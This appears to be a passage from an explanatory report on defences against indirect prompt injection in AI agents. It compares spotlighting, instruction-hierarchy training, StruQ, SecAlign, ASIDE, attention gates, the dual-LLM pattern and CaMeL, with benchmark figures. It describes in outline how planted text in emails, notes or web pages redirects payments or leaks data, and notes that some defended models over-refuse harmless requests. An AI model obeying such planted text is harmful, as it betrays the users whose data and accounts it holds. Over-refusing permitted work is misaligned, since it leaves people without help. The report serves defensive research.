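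*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) converted three existing benchmarks of agents' abilities into tests of prompt injection. AppWorld covers everyday tasks in simulated consumer apps, VitaBench covers customer service, and Terminal-Bench covers work at a command line. The agent ran on a DeepSeek model, and the attacks could be adjusted to it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) compared defences on three open-weight models. Both papers also tried repeating the user's request after the retrieved text, which developers call sandwiching. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, by benchmark for *MetaPI* and by model for the other paper.

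| Benchmark or model | No defence | Delimiters | Request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 50.0 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| VitaBench | 45.9 | 20.0 | 24.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 44.4 | 37.8 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2 | 13.2 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.8 | 25.1 | 16.9 |

Delimiters lowered the rate every time, though by only about an eighth on gpt-oss-120b. Repeating the user's request lowered it more in five of the six comparisons, even though repetition only puts the user's words last and doesn't tell the model who wrote what. An enforced label ought to beat a reminder, so this is some further evidence that delimiters work as a cue. However, several of the gaps are small. Wang and colleagues had only 45 attacks for Terminal-Bench, so the drop from 44.4 to 37.8 per cent is a difference of three attacks.

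Delimiters are attractive because they interfere little with the agent's work. On AppWorld, the agent's score on tasks with no attack fell from 82.5 to 80.4 per cent with delimiters, and to 73.6 per cent when the software repeated the request. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attacks succeeded much more often against published defences, including spotlighting, when the attackers adapted to the defence.

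Wang and colleagues also separated attacks that add an action from attacks that redirect one the agent was already going to take, such as by changing the recipient of a payment. On AppWorld, the redirecting attacks succeeded more often. Marks are poorly suited to stopping them because the notice tells the assistant not to obey the meeting notes but doesn't help it choose between a genuine address for Bob and a false one. *PARSE* (2026), a paper on agents that handle professional documents, similarly objects that marking helps against planted text that is obviously an instruction but provides no signal when the text resembles the rest of the document.

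### How Microsoft uses spotlighting now

Microsoft announced spotlighting as a product feature at its Build conference in 2025. It is part of Prompt Shields, a service that scans prompts and documents for attacks on models running on the company's Foundry platform. When the feature entered public preview, Microsoft cited the 2024 research, in which spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks on GPT models from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent.

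Microsoft's spotlighting feature is still in preview and off by default, according to the current documentation. It uses base64, which did best in the 2024 tests, so the 2026 figures for delimiters are weak evidence of how well it works. Microsoft doesn't charge separately for the feature, but encoded documents use more tokens, which can raise the bill or push a large document over the model's input limit. Replies also occasionally mention, unprompted, that a document was in base64.

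Microsoft makes modest claims for spotlighting in its security guidance. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Microsoft classes spotlighting as probabilistic and designs its systems assuming that some injections will get through. *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, part of Microsoft's zero trust guidance, lists spotlighting as one of ten measures, alongside least privilege and human approval of risky actions. Microsoft (2026) omits spotlighting from its recommendations for agents that take actions as well as read, which are to inspect what tools send to the model, restrict the agent's autonomy and require approval for high-impact steps.

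### A mark compared with a credential

Spotlighting software marks all text that arrives by a certain route, without anyone checking who wrote it. In the meeting notes, a line that a colleague wrote honestly gets the same mark as a line that somebody added later. Like a credential, the mark travels with something and affects how far a system trusts it, but an organisation issues a credential to a particular person or program after establishing who that is.

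The mark also cannot show what a text's author is entitled to do. Wang and colleagues use a finer rule to decide what counts as an attack. Under their rule, job candidates may describe their own qualifications but may not tell the recruiter's agent to hire them. The notice in the system prompt usually just tells the model not to obey anything marked, which rules out even legitimate requests, such as the one for a confirmation code in *RAISED*.

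Zero trust and spotlighting also have opposite defaults. A zero trust system denies requests that lack a credential, but under spotlighting, unmarked text gets more trust than marked text. If a developer overlooks a source, its text enters the window looking like the developer's own. Some sources are hard to mark. Microsoft discusses tool descriptions that an outside supplier can change after a company has approved the tool. The developer can't mark those descriptions as text to disregard, because the model has to follow them.

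A person requesting access can't influence how a policy engine interprets their credential. With spotlighting, only the model interprets the mark, and it processes the mark together with the planted text, which could influence that interpretation. Hines and colleagues compare this to early telephone networks, which carried control tones and callers' voices on the same line at different frequencies. This stopped accidental interference, but people learned to imitate the tones and make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate network, much as NIST separates the control plane from the data plane. Hines and colleagues consider spotlighting closer to using different frequencies, and they know of no straightforward way to give current models an equivalent of the separate network.

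If the model ignores the mark, nothing else in spotlighting stops a harmful tool call. The call goes out as it would have without the mark, whereas a policy enforcement point keeps the connection closed until the policy engine approves it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a version of this point. One of its cases is an agent that summarises an email while holding the user's account number and a tool for fetching web pages. Dongol calls such an agent secure if planted text cannot make it leak anything that it would not also leak with a model that never obeys untrusted text. The marking can be any transformation that keeps different texts different, including delimiters and base64.

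Dongol showed that, for every such marking, a model could behave in a way that leaks the account number. The agent is secure if one assumes that the model honours the mark. The proof considers the worst possible model, so it doesn't estimate how often a real one would fail. It does mean that even an unguessable mark can't guarantee security by itself, and that any guarantee would have to come from how developers train or build the model.

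## Training or building the separation into the model

Developers who control a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can try to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model. They can train it to follow instructions only from certain text, change how it represents untrusted text, or change how strongly it attends to that text. Comparing these methods requires a measure of how well a model separates instructions from data, and researchers had no established one until 2024.

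### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, an instruction and some data. They take a task *s*, data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short, unrelated instruction. They run the model once with the probe in the data and once with the probe in the instruction, then compare the outputs. The separation score is the average difference:

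sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

D measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ, and E is the average over many examples. A model that joined its two inputs would score 0, because it would respond the same way wherever the probe was.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, since a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore look for a "witness", a word that almost always appears if the model obeys the probe and almost never appears otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The model has obeyed the probe if its answer contains the word "murder". The practical score takes the examples in which the model obeys the probe when it is in the instruction, and measures the share of these in which the model doesn't obey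 it when it is in the data. A separate utility score measures the share of all examples in which the model obeys the probe when it is in the instruction.

Researchers built a dataset of 9,160 examples, called SEP, and tested nine models that were current in 2024. They put the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Separation scores ranged from 13.3 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to 73.2 per cent for Google's Gemma 2B, with GPT-4 at 20.8 per cent. The more capable model in a family tended to score lower, perhaps because it could carry out both the instructed task and the one in the data. The set-up was somewhat unfair to the models because their makers had trained them to obey users' messages.

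A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's separation score to 95.3 per cent, though GPT-4 had helped to generate the dataset. Fine-tuning, or further training, raised the seven open models' average score from 37.5 to 95.5 per cent, but lowered their average utility from 67.8 to 50.0 per cent. Zverev and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data probably wouldn't solve the problem, and suggested changing the architecture.

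The probes were harmless questions, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model would resist a determined attacker. A model also gets full marks if it skips the probe entirely, even if the task required translating or counting it.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. The model was meant to follow a lower-ranking instruction if it was consistent with the higher-ranking ones, and otherwise to ignore it or refuse. For example, a car sales assistant should agree to a user's request to speak Spanish, but not to a request to become a gardening assistant.

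To teach the model which instructions to follow, the researchers split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The correct response was the poem that the whole request would have produced. To teach the model which instructions to ignore, they used the answer it would have given if it had never seen them. For web browsing, they trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for confusing the first model. The correct response was again the answer the first model would have given without the planted instructions.

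Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63 per cent. Robustness improved by up to 34 per cent against kinds of attack left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than the browser. On two tests made up of harmless requests designed to look like attacks, the model became more likely to refuse. Wallace and colleagues thought that the model probably remained vulnerable to powerful attacks, and left open whether any model could become robust enough for high-stakes work as an agent.

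*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations at the top as more serious. Such a ranking resembles an access policy, but as with spotlighting, nothing enforces it except the model that reads the planted text.

### Reserved delimiters and preference training

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines training with a stricter input format. The developer supplies the instruction and the data separately to a program called the front end. The front end deletes anything in the data that would turn into one of the tokens reserved for delimiters, repeating the search until nothing is left to delete. It then joins the instruction and the data with delimiters made of those tokens. An outsider therefore can't write a reserved delimiter, even if they know the format.

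The model still has to learn what the delimiters mean. Chen and colleagues left half of their training examples unchanged. In most of the rest, they took an instruction from another example, planted it in the data, and kept the answer to the original instruction as the correct answer. They trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B this way, then tested whether planted text could make the models print a particular word.

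Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time, whereas some had succeeded 96 per cent of the time on models without this training. Automated attacks, which tailored the planted text to each example, succeeded much more often. The strongest, which had access to the model's internals, succeeded 58 per cent of the time on Llama and 56 per cent on Mistral, down from 97 and 99 per cent. Scores for ordinary usefulness hardly changed. The front end thus provides a firm guarantee about the delimiters, but the model has only been trained to follow them and does not always do so.

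*SecAlign* (2024) reinforces this separation by training the model on a wrong answer as well as a right one. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describes a test for prime numbers but also contains an added question about whether dinosaurs exist. Training makes the model more likely to write the function and less likely to answer the question. Developers can generate these pairs automatically by combining existing examples, so nobody has to judge the answers by hand.

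### How models infer who is speaking

A trained model might resist a planted instruction because it identifies the text as tool output, or because the instruction resembles attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorization. Only role perception should carry over to an unfamiliar attack.

Their finding that writing style outweighs role tags suggested that role perception was weak. They then tested whether confusion about roles affects a model's behaviour. They took one command to send a file to an outside server, surrounded it with 212 different wordings and placed it in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Before the agent produced any output, their classifier estimated how strongly the model represented the command as the user's own words. In a sample of 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the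 group with the lowest estimates and 70 per cent in the group with the highest. The command never changed, so the difference can't come from the model recognising a forbidden request.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on memorization, which is a broad conclusion to draw from probing four mid-sized models. They also point out that memorization has a practical drawback, since a model that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will sometimes refuse when the user does want to upload one.

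### ASIDE

Training alone leaves the model to infer where text came from, and an outsider can imitate many of the clues it relies on. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) adds a clue that an outsider can't imitate. The developer's software labels each token as instruction or data according to its source, and the model gives data tokens a different embedding.

ASIDE makes the new embedding by splitting the old one into pairs of numbers and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). If the embedding of "send" begins with 0.3 and 0.8 in an instruction, it begins with −0.8 and 0.3 in an email. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters to train, but the model needs fine-tuning to work with the rotated embeddings. Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 ordinary examples that contained no attacks.

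The ASIDE paper compared its models with conventional ones that had the same fine-tuning, plus delimiters and a notice about which text was data. Across six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, ASIDE raised the SEP score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. Average attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one test of indirect injection and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another. The model followed planted text almost twice as often when that text had instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings, which is good evidence that the rotation itself caused the improvement.

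In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100 per cent accuracy from the first layer. Yet attacks on the second of those tests succeeded 41.3 per cent of the time, compared with 43.3 per cent for the conventional version. The model often followed injected instructions even though its activations marked them as data, which supports the earlier objection to exempting tagged embeddings from the inseparability theorem.

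Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges between user and model, and ASIDE requires the developer to know in advance which text is data. Both limits matter for agents, which run for many rounds and load material from many sources.

### Attention gates

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, intervene later, in the attention mechanism. Each layer of a model contains many attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens. Some heads seem to specialise in following instructions and others in copying or looking up content. If so, a developer could stop the instruction-following heads from reading untrusted text and let the others keep reading it.

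The developer's software assigns every token to a trusted or untrusted channel, with a third channel for the formatting tokens between messages. Each head then learns a gate γ between 0 and 1 for each channel. If *w*ⱼ is the weight that the head would normally give to token *j*, its new weight is

*w*ⱼγⱼ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢγᵢ

If a head would otherwise divide its attention equally between the user's request and an email, a gate of 1 on the request and 0.1 on the email would give the request about 91 per cent and the email 9 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B has only 46,080 gate values to learn, and the rest of the model stays unchanged. Shilov and colleagues trained these values on preference pairs like those used for SecAlign.

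To test the gates, they trained a smaller language model to write injections for each target, rewarding it when the injections worked. They then gave it goals it had not seen, taken from InjecAgent, a set of simulated tasks for agents. The table shows the highest success rate, in per cent, that any of these attackers reached.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97 | 85 | 10 |
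| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 82 | 1 |

OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b to follow an instruction hierarchy, so the 97 per cent also shows that this training did little against this attacker. The gates were much less effective when the attacker had full access to the model's weights. On gpt-oss-20b, such an attack still reached a 50 per cent success rate, although it needed about three times as much computation as without the gates.

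Shilov and colleagues used the role classifiers that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell devised and found that gpt-oss-20b recognised tool output as tool output much more reliably with the gates. However, when the gated model summarised emails that contained planted instructions, it flagged the instructions 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent without the gates. A user might prefer an assistant that both ignores a planted instruction and mentions it.

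The effect on ordinary work varied. On a reasoning test that includes five sample questions in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.3 per cent without a defence, 54.8 per cent with gates and 16.1 per cent with SecAlign, because the SecAlign version often answered a sample question instead of the real one. Shilov and colleagues blame the narrow training data and think that more varied examples might help. But on AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks for agents, SecAlign raised the share of tasks that Llama completed from 33.7 to 41.7 per cent, while the gates cut it to 18.3 per cent. When the researchers adapted ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, the model mostly lost the ability to make usable tool calls.

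### What defences do to the content

The SEP score doesn't penalize models for skipping text. This is a serious gap, because an assistant translating a contract, for example, must also translate the contract's instructions to the tenant. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,168 examples in which a model's answer shows whether it obeyed a probe, treated it as data or ignored it. In one example, the model has to list every university in a document, and somebody has inserted a question asking which state Stanford is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California", one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

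The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages. The rows don't add up to 100, because a model can obey a probe and also treat it as data, and some answers fit no category.

| Version | Obeyed | Ignored | Treated as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1 | 7.7 | 50.2 |
| ASIDE | 5.7 | 24.7 | 39.6 |
| SecAlign | 0.7 | 26.1 | 67.0 |

Both defences made the model leave out more text. With SecAlign, the model also treated more probes as data, because many that it had previously obeyed now appeared in its answer as content. With ASIDE, it handled fewer probes correctly than the undefended model did. A test that counted only successful attacks would make both defences look strong and would not show this difference.

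Hermon and colleagues tried 48 combinations of model and settings, and none did very well at both avoiding obeying the probe and avoiding ignoring it. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided obeying it 85.2 per cent of the time and avoided ignoring it 67.7 per cent of the time. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 63.4 and 90.4 per cent. Obeying usually meant answering a trivial question, so the obedience figures don't measure how often a model was seriously compromised.

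The loss of content seems to come largely from what developers reward. Hermon and colleagues further trained a SecAlign model to prefer treating a probe as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On a document-editing task left out of the training, the share of probes treated as data rose from 43.2 to 80.6 per cent, and the model still obeyed fewer than 1 per cent. They used fixed probes, so it isn't clear whether the improvement would hold against an attacker who adapted to it.

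### Low failure rates and persistent attackers

Some developers would accept a model that occasionally fails, as people accept spam filters that occasionally fail. Wallace and colleagues mention such filters, along with browsers that detect unsafe websites, as the sort of safeguard they expect to grow up around agents. Hermon and colleagues give this view a mathematical form. If dropping a harmless passage costs *F* and obeying a malicious one costs *S*, a system should drop any passage whose chance of being malicious is greater than

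*F* / (*F* + *S*)

The threshold is 1 per cent if obeying a malicious passage is 99 times as bad as losing a harmless one, and 50 per cent if the two are equally bad. A translation service and an agent that makes payments should therefore treat the same sentence differently, and neither needs a failure rate of zero.

The opposing view is that a security boundary has to hold against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists a particular wording once will probably resist it again, but an attacker who can see what fails will change the wording.

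The figures for commercial models depend heavily on whether the attacker can train against the model. In 252 simulated agent tasks with fixed injections, Hermon and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.4. Shilov and colleagues also recorded none against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with InjecAgent's standard injections, but an attacker they trained against Luna succeeded 36 per cent of the time. They cite earlier work in which the same method reached 92 per cent against models in the GPT-5 series and 77 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4. Commercial models may well be improving, but a score of zero on fixed injections is weak evidence that a model is secure. These tests used simulated environments, and a finished product may have other safeguards around the model.

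A low failure rate is a reasonable standard when failures do limited damage or when few people have a reason to attack. An assistant that summarises news articles for one reader probably meets both conditions. The case for accepting a low failure rate is much weaker for an agent that holds private files and can send them to strangers, because it assumes a fixed chance that a passage is malicious, and an attacker can write passages that the system will judge to be safe. For such an agent, the better measure is the effort an attack requires. The gates raised that effort considerably, but Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of tests can establish security and that a capable, motivated attacker might still succeed. By contrast, a policy enforcement point that blocks a forbidden action will block it no matter how many times someone requests it.

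### Following a set-up guide

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would be wrong for some tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program by following the set-up guide on the program's website. The guide consists of instructions from a stranger, and the agent has to follow them to do what the user wants.

Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction it encountered while browsing, which would rule this task out. They list that rule as something to refine. Shilov and colleagues give installing software as a case where strict separation doesn't apply. Their gates enforce the separation between trusted and untrusted text, but someone else has to decide which text is which.

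Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, argue that the only secure way to support such tasks is for the user to label the relevant text as trusted. Their system makes the model list the instructions it intends to follow and traces each one to its source. If an instruction came from an untrusted source, the system can ask the user to confirm it before the agent acts. Someone installing a program would then see the guide's steps and could approve them.

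This is closer to zero trust than letting the model guess, because the authority comes from a person entitled to give it. But the label covers the whole guide, including any line an intruder added to the page. With ASIDE the guide would get ordinary instruction embeddings, and with gates it would move to the trusted channel, so either way the model would lose its protection against that line. Asking for confirmation helps only if the user understands the steps, and many people who need a set-up guide would not know what a given command does.

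The user also wants the guide to have authority only over the installation. Zverev and colleagues suggest that further rotations could represent more than two ranks. But a rank only determines which text takes priority in a conflict, and does not limit what instructions the text may contain. A guide can reasonably include instructions to download a package and change a setting, but the same rank would also cover an instruction to upload the user's private files. To prevent that, the developer would need to limit the agent's actions, for example by listing the folders and network addresses it may use during the installation.

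## Using one model to read and another to act

With marking, training and attention gates, a single model still reads strangers' text and chooses the agent's actions. Willison (2023) proposed dividing these jobs between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", assumed that nobody would soon make a single model safe, and asked what assistants developers could build in the meantime.

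### The dual-LLM pattern

In Willison's design, a privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, an ordinary program, runs the tools, stores the results and decides which text each model receives.

Willison's example is a user who asks for a summary of their latest email:

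1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and names the result `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name, without showing the text to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model.
5. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends it to the quarantined model, which writes the summary.
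6. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
7. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller puts the summary on the screen.

If the email contains a planted instruction, the quarantined model may well follow it and write something other than a summary. But that model can't send or delete anything, and the privileged model, which can, never receives the instruction. The protection therefore doesn't depend on either model detecting an attack.

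The separation depends on the controller never passing the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model. A summary of hostile text can carry the hostile instruction, and so can a summary of that summary. Willison allows an exception for answers that the controller can check against a fixed list of categories.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes all the protection. Each new feature is another chance to make that mistake. A planted instruction could also turn the summary shown to the user into a persuasive request to copy private data into a web page. Neither model needs a tool for this attack, because the user sends the data. Willison suggested that assistants should show links and images only from approved sites, and perhaps warn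 users about suspicious requests to copy and paste.

### What the meeting notes still decide

For Bob's document, the privileged model can plan every step from the user's request alone, so the person who edited the notes can't add steps such as deleting a file or forwarding the user's mail.

An agent's control flow is the choice and order of its actions, and its data flow is the values that pass from one action to the next. The dual-LLM pattern fixes the control flow before either model reads the notes. But the quarantined model still takes the file name and the address from the notes, and someone who can edit the notes can change either one by entering a false value or planting an instruction for that model. The assistant would then follow the user's plan exactly but send the wrong file or send it to the wrong person.

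Google DeepMind's researchers pointed out this gap in their 2025 CaMeL paper, and Willison acknowledged that it was new to him. The gap is another example of Hardy's confused deputy problem. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of agents, describes the division between the two models as a separation of duty that blocks an attacker's influence on control flow. A second mechanism is needed to block influence on data flow. It labels each value with its origin and prevents its use where that origin isn't acceptable.

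The risk also depends on what the privileged model includes in its questions. In Dongol's formal model of the pattern, planted text can only corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but that answer may depend on everything in the question, including secrets. A question containing a stranger's email and the user's account number is therefore riskier than one containing only the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues raise a related problem with an assistant that drafts replies. Even if the privileged model never reads a draft, the quarantined model may have added private information to it or an injection aimed at the recipient's assistant.

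### Plans made before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They ask instead which limited agents can do useful work safely. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs, including the dual-LLM pattern, that follow this principle to varying degrees.

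The strictest pattern is the action selector, which picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A shop's chatbot could use it to send customers a link to their last order, but not to tell them what the order contained. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything, and can then use what it reads to fill in their inputs. The code-then-execute pattern, which CaMeL follows, replaces the list with a program that can call quarantined models to process text. One of the other two patterns sends each document to a separate model whose answer is tightly restricted. The other removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply, in case the prompt is malicious.

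Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the plan-first approach with a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The plan is to read the calendar and then email John Doe's address. Someone who plants text in a calendar entry can change the body of the email but not its recipient. The email to Bob lacks this protection, because the user gave John Doe's address in the request but left the agent to find Bob's in the notes. A fixed plan protects whatever the user has specified, so the same design can be much safer for one request than for a very similar one.

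A fixed list of tools can also permit actions the user didn't intend. An agent whose plan contains only commands to find and move files can still move the wrong files to a public folder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues nevertheless expect an email assistant to lose little by planning first, since its choice of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. The plan would need some flexibility. For example, an assistant asked to tell regular collaborators about a holiday doesn't know in advance how many people it has to write to.

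### How CaMeL checks a value

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a check on data flow. The privileged model writes its plan in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language that current models write well. A simplified plan for Bob's document might look like this:

```
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
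document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line and records which values came from which others. In this plan, `address` came from `notes`, so it is no more trustworthy than the notes. The interpreter also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the inputs with a policy for that tool.

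Willison explains the policies with a similar program that sends Bob a reminder. The agent may always read the user's last email, but it may send a message only to a trusted recipient. If the extracted address is already trusted under the user's policies, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user. In the example of Bob's document, the policy would therefore stop the last line of the plan from sending the document to a stranger's address in the notes, even if the quarantined model had been completely fooled.

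"Capability" means different things in Hardy's work and in CaMeL. Hardy's capabilities are references that carry permission to use a file. CaMeL's are closer to information-flow labels, which describe a value and leave a policy to determine whether the tool call is allowed. CaMeL's labels record whether the file name came from the user or from the notes, which an ordinary tool call does not.

CaMeL's guarantee has two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define as keeping an agent within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Retrieved text may decide which branch of the plan the agent takes, but can't add a branch. The second is that every tool call satisfies the policies, and this is only as good as the policies. If an editor replaced the document's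 name with that of another file Bob may read, a rule about recipients and readers would let the wrong file through. The guarantee also doesn't cover a false summary, or hostile text the user has pasted into the request. *The LLMbda Calculus* raises the more theoretical objection that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar Microsoft system, has a sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs agents can write.

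Somebody also has to write the policies. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, reproduce a simple one that lets the agent create a calendar event if all the attendees are trusted. The rule takes a few lines of code, but someone must still decide who counts as trusted, keep that list up to date and write further rules for the other tools. CaMeL's designers list this work among its main limitations, along with the risk that users will tire of approving actions. Willison says that after two decades in application security he still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's system of access rules, and he is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about such policies. Researchers seem to find writing policies a burden too. *AutoDojo* (2026), which compared defences on two benchmarks, left CaMeL out of one because CaMeL would have needed extensive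 policies for each set of tasks.

### A control plane for the agent

CaMeL and the dual-LLM pattern restore the separation between the control plane and the data plane. The notes cannot reach the model that chooses the actions, just as a downloaded report cannot reach the firewall's configuration. The privileged model's context window is still an implicit trust zone, but it holds only text from people entitled to give the agent instructions. The quarantined model has the least privilege possible for a reader, since it can only return an answer.

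CaMeL's policies restore another part of zero trust, the separate decision on each request. The interpreter is both the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point, and it bases each decision partly on where the tool call's inputs came from, which an ordinary access check ignores. Without policies, an agent with a fixed plan would send the document to whatever address the quarantined model returned.

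Neither design checks whether the notes are accurate. A policy can establish that the user trusts an address, but not that Bob asked for this document at the meeting. Rose and colleagues accepted the same limit for people, who can misuse the access their accounts legitimately have.

The division can also improve privacy. The privileged model needs to be capable, because it writes the program, but a smaller model can do the reading. A user could run the smaller model on their own computer, so the company that supplies the privileged model would never see the user's mail.

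### Measured protection and lost tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, messaging and travel applications, and 35 attacker goals. CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes CaMeL on other grounds but agrees that it stops nearly all of the benchmark's attacks while leaving the agent useful.

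Peters-Gill and colleagues ran an independent test with newer models. In each application, they divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialist agents, and an orchestrator received the user's request and delegated the work. CaMeL protected every agent, but the researchers set no policies, so the test covers only control flow. The table gives the percentage of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model.

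| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On average, the attacks' success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent, with nearly all of the improvement coming from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, so this test can't show whether CaMeL protects it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt might still get through. The argument for using CaMeL with such a model is that its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the test included.

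The few attacks that still worked all exploited the same gap between agents. When one agent delegates to another, the second treats the message as its user's instructions and writes a new plan from it, so any retrieved text in the message becomes trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any such hierarchy with an untrusted tool, protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole hierarchy if agents can freely pass on what they retrieve. They fix this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and values. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel, and the second agent's privileged model can't see the values. With this change, no attack succeeded against any of the five models.

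Protection made the agents substantially worse at ordinary work. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested them on 112 tasks that could be completed as written from AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The tasks were harder partly because the privileged model has to write code for results it will never see. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format, but with CaMeL the developer has to describe the format in advance.

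### Agents that use a screen or a website

Computer-use agents are harder to plan for than a program that sends email, which has a known purpose and known inputs. They take in screenshots and reply with clicks and keystrokes, and the next click usually depends on what has just appeared. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that a privileged model could plan for much of this without seeing the screen. The privileged model writes a program with branches for expected situations, such as a browser that is already open. While the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen, another call to a quarantined model checks the description against the expected situation, and the interpreter picks a branch.

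The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Many branches in the longer plans never ran. Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed as an ordinary agent, the version with a fixed plan completed 28.4 per cent on the first attempt. It completed 56.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, but a user would get that higher rate only if something could pick out the successful plan.

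The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. A version based on FIDES, which consults the planner after every step but hides the results from it, used 29.6 times as many.

Policies are of little use when an agent acts by clicking on a screen. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but the position of a click doesn't show what the click will do unless one knows what is there. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran their system without policies. They found that misleading content on a page could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of its own plan, and that the additional checks they tried did not reliably prevent this.

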